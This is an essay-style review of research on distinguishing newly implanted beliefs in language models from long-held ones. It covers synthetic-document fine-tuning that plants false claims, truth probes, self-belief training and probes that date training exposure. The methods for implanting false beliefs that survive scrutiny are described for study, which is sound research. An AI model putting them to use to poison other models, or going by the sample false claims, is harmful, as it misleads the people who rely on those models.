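When researchers implant a belief, they know when the model acquired it and can test whether it behaves like an older one. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false beliefs in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. One was that cakes bake best at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F. They compared three methods: a persuasive prompt, editing the weights that link a subject to a particular fact, and synthetic document fine-tuning. The last method trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as articles and textbooks, written as if the claim were true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

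To test whether a belief was general, the researchers gave the model tasks that depended on it indirectly. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Prompting and synthetic documents passed this test on most claims. Direct editing often changed one consequence of a claim but not the others.

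Of the two successful methods, prompting produced beliefs that often collapsed under scrutiny, while most beliefs from synthetic documents survived. The researchers told the model that its developers had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the error in a text that repeated the implanted claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. In a test on Qwen3-32B, up to 1,200 tokens of critical thinking did not consistently weaken the implanted beliefs. In one trace, the model wrote that 350°F was the common advice, considered both temperatures and still chose the implanted 450°F.

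Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were held less firmly. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used that law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. On a dispositional account, the model's state is an in-between case of belief.

The internal evidence depended on how strict the probe was. Ordinary truth probes, trained on other facts, usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false, whether the claim came from a prompt or from documents. The researchers then trained a stricter probe on a smaller model in which they had implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones. This probe had to recognise false claims on topics outside its training data, and it caught most of them. It did worse on the most plausible implants, missing all the false claims about events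 after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about slightly earlier events.

Even when the stricter probe identified an implanted belief, it may not have detected disbelief. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe seems to have used this difference. Such signs of where a belief came from don't show that the model disbelieves it, since a person can remember reading a fact in an odd newspaper article and still believe it as firmly as any other.

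Implanting a belief can also change a model more widely than the researchers intend. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, measured how much training chatbots on synthetic documents led them to treat unrelated fictions as real. Qwen3-14B's estimate of the chance that Harry Potter is real rose from 1% to 55% after training on documents about how certain AI systems behave. An experimenter whose model accepts an implanted claim should therefore check whether the model has become more credulous in general.

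Nutter and colleagues found that this general credulity depended on when the model was trained on the documents. They trained the same kind of model on them before its chatbot training, then added the resulting change in weights to the finished chatbot. This version believed in the companies and other things invented for the documents just as strongly, but gave Harry Potter only a 25% chance of being real. Adding a special tag to the start of each document also helped, roughly halving one chatbot's belief in fictional and made-up things. Slocum and colleagues used such a tag, so general credulity probably explains less of their results. Still, a belief implanted in a finished chatbot is an imperfect substitute for one it acquired in pretraining.

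### Beliefs that the training never stated

Training can also produce a belief-like disposition without stating the proposition. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) started from Aaron Beck's theory of how people's beliefs about themselves shape their reactions, attention and behaviour. They trained ten models on 343 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each version of a model learned reactions expressing one of six beliefs: that the speaker was worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. The replies hardly ever named the belief.

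They then gave the models a questionnaire that offered six replies to each situation, one for each belief. It covered things that the training had not, such as how the speaker copes with setbacks and explains events. The models chose the reply that matched the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before. Training on neutral reactions did not reproduce this shift, and a general turn towards gloom or cheerfulness did not fully explain it. Among replies with the same positive or negative tone, the models chose the one that matched the trained belief about half the time, compared with a third under an even split.

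The effects extended to unrelated tasks. Models trained on the reactions of someone who feels incapable chose "I don't know" more often on factual questions. Even on questions that both versions got right when they had to answer, training on "incapable" reactions made a model pick that option between 2.7 and 5.6 times as frequently as training on "capable" ones did. A model's first answer of "I don't know" may therefore reflect what it has learned to say about itself, even if it has stored the fact.

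It is less clear that each model acquired the specific belief. Training on "unlovable" reactions increased the choice of "worthless" replies more than "unlovable" ones. When the researchers corrected one model's scores for its tendency to choose certain replies whatever the situation, the shift fell to about six points and no longer favoured the trained belief. The training may therefore have produced a general tendency to choose certain self-descriptions, whereas a person's belief about themselves would involve more than that. The shift kept 44% to 88% of its original size when the researchers replaced the original role with that of a helpful assistant or removed the role. They didn't test whether contrary evidence would change it.

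Stating or describing the belief in the prompt, without any training, reproduced most of the effects on behaviour. An observer who saw only a model's choices on these tasks would therefore struggle to tell whether the model's view of itself came from its weights or its instructions.

### Dating a belief of unknown origin

None of these tests can reliably separate an old belief from a new one when nobody knows where it came from. How firmly a model holds a belief is a poor guide to how long it has held it. An instruction to treat a coin's bias as fixed can outweigh any number of tosses as soon as the model reads it, while one baseless objection can overturn a fact the model learned in training. Slocum and colleagues' newly implanted beliefs also survived the scrutiny one would use to identify a long-held belief. Their stricter probe could separate many implanted beliefs from genuine knowledge,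 but it missed the most plausible implants. They also had to train it on examples whose origin they knew.

Starting a new conversation at least removes any belief that only the old instance held. But many chatbots now carry notes from one conversation to the next, so the experimenter has to turn this feature off. Telling the model to ignore its instructions and answer from common sense can also expose a belief that a prompt has imposed, as it often did in Slocum and colleagues' experiments.

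An experimenter with saved versions of a model from different stages of training can ask each version the same question. If early versions answer at random and later ones consistently name Tanganyika, the disposition to give that answer arose in between. This method can date a disposition but doesn't show what produces it. The first version to give 46 as the number of primes below 200 may have just learned the number or just become able to count the primes on a first pass. Companies also rarely release these earlier versions.

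Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, come closest to a test that dates a belief from a single model. They trained a small Llama model on six sets of facts about famous people, one set after another. They replaced the people's names with random strings so that the model couldn't draw on what it already knew. A linear probe could then tell from the activations whether a name came from the first set or the last with about 90% accuracy, even for names not in the probe's training data. With extra training, the model itself correctly reported which set a name came from about 80% of the time.

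The probe seems to respond mainly to how recently the model was trained on something, not to when it first learned it. When the researchers trained the model on an old set again, that set moved to the "most recent" end. Training longer on a set also made it look more recent. After 30 further passes through all six sets mixed together, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Ordinary pretraining also mixes its material, and a famous lake appears in it many times. The researchers also needed to know the training order to build the probe. For "Tanganyika", such a probe might show that the model had seen the name, but not whether it had stored the comparison with Malawi or was making it for the first time.
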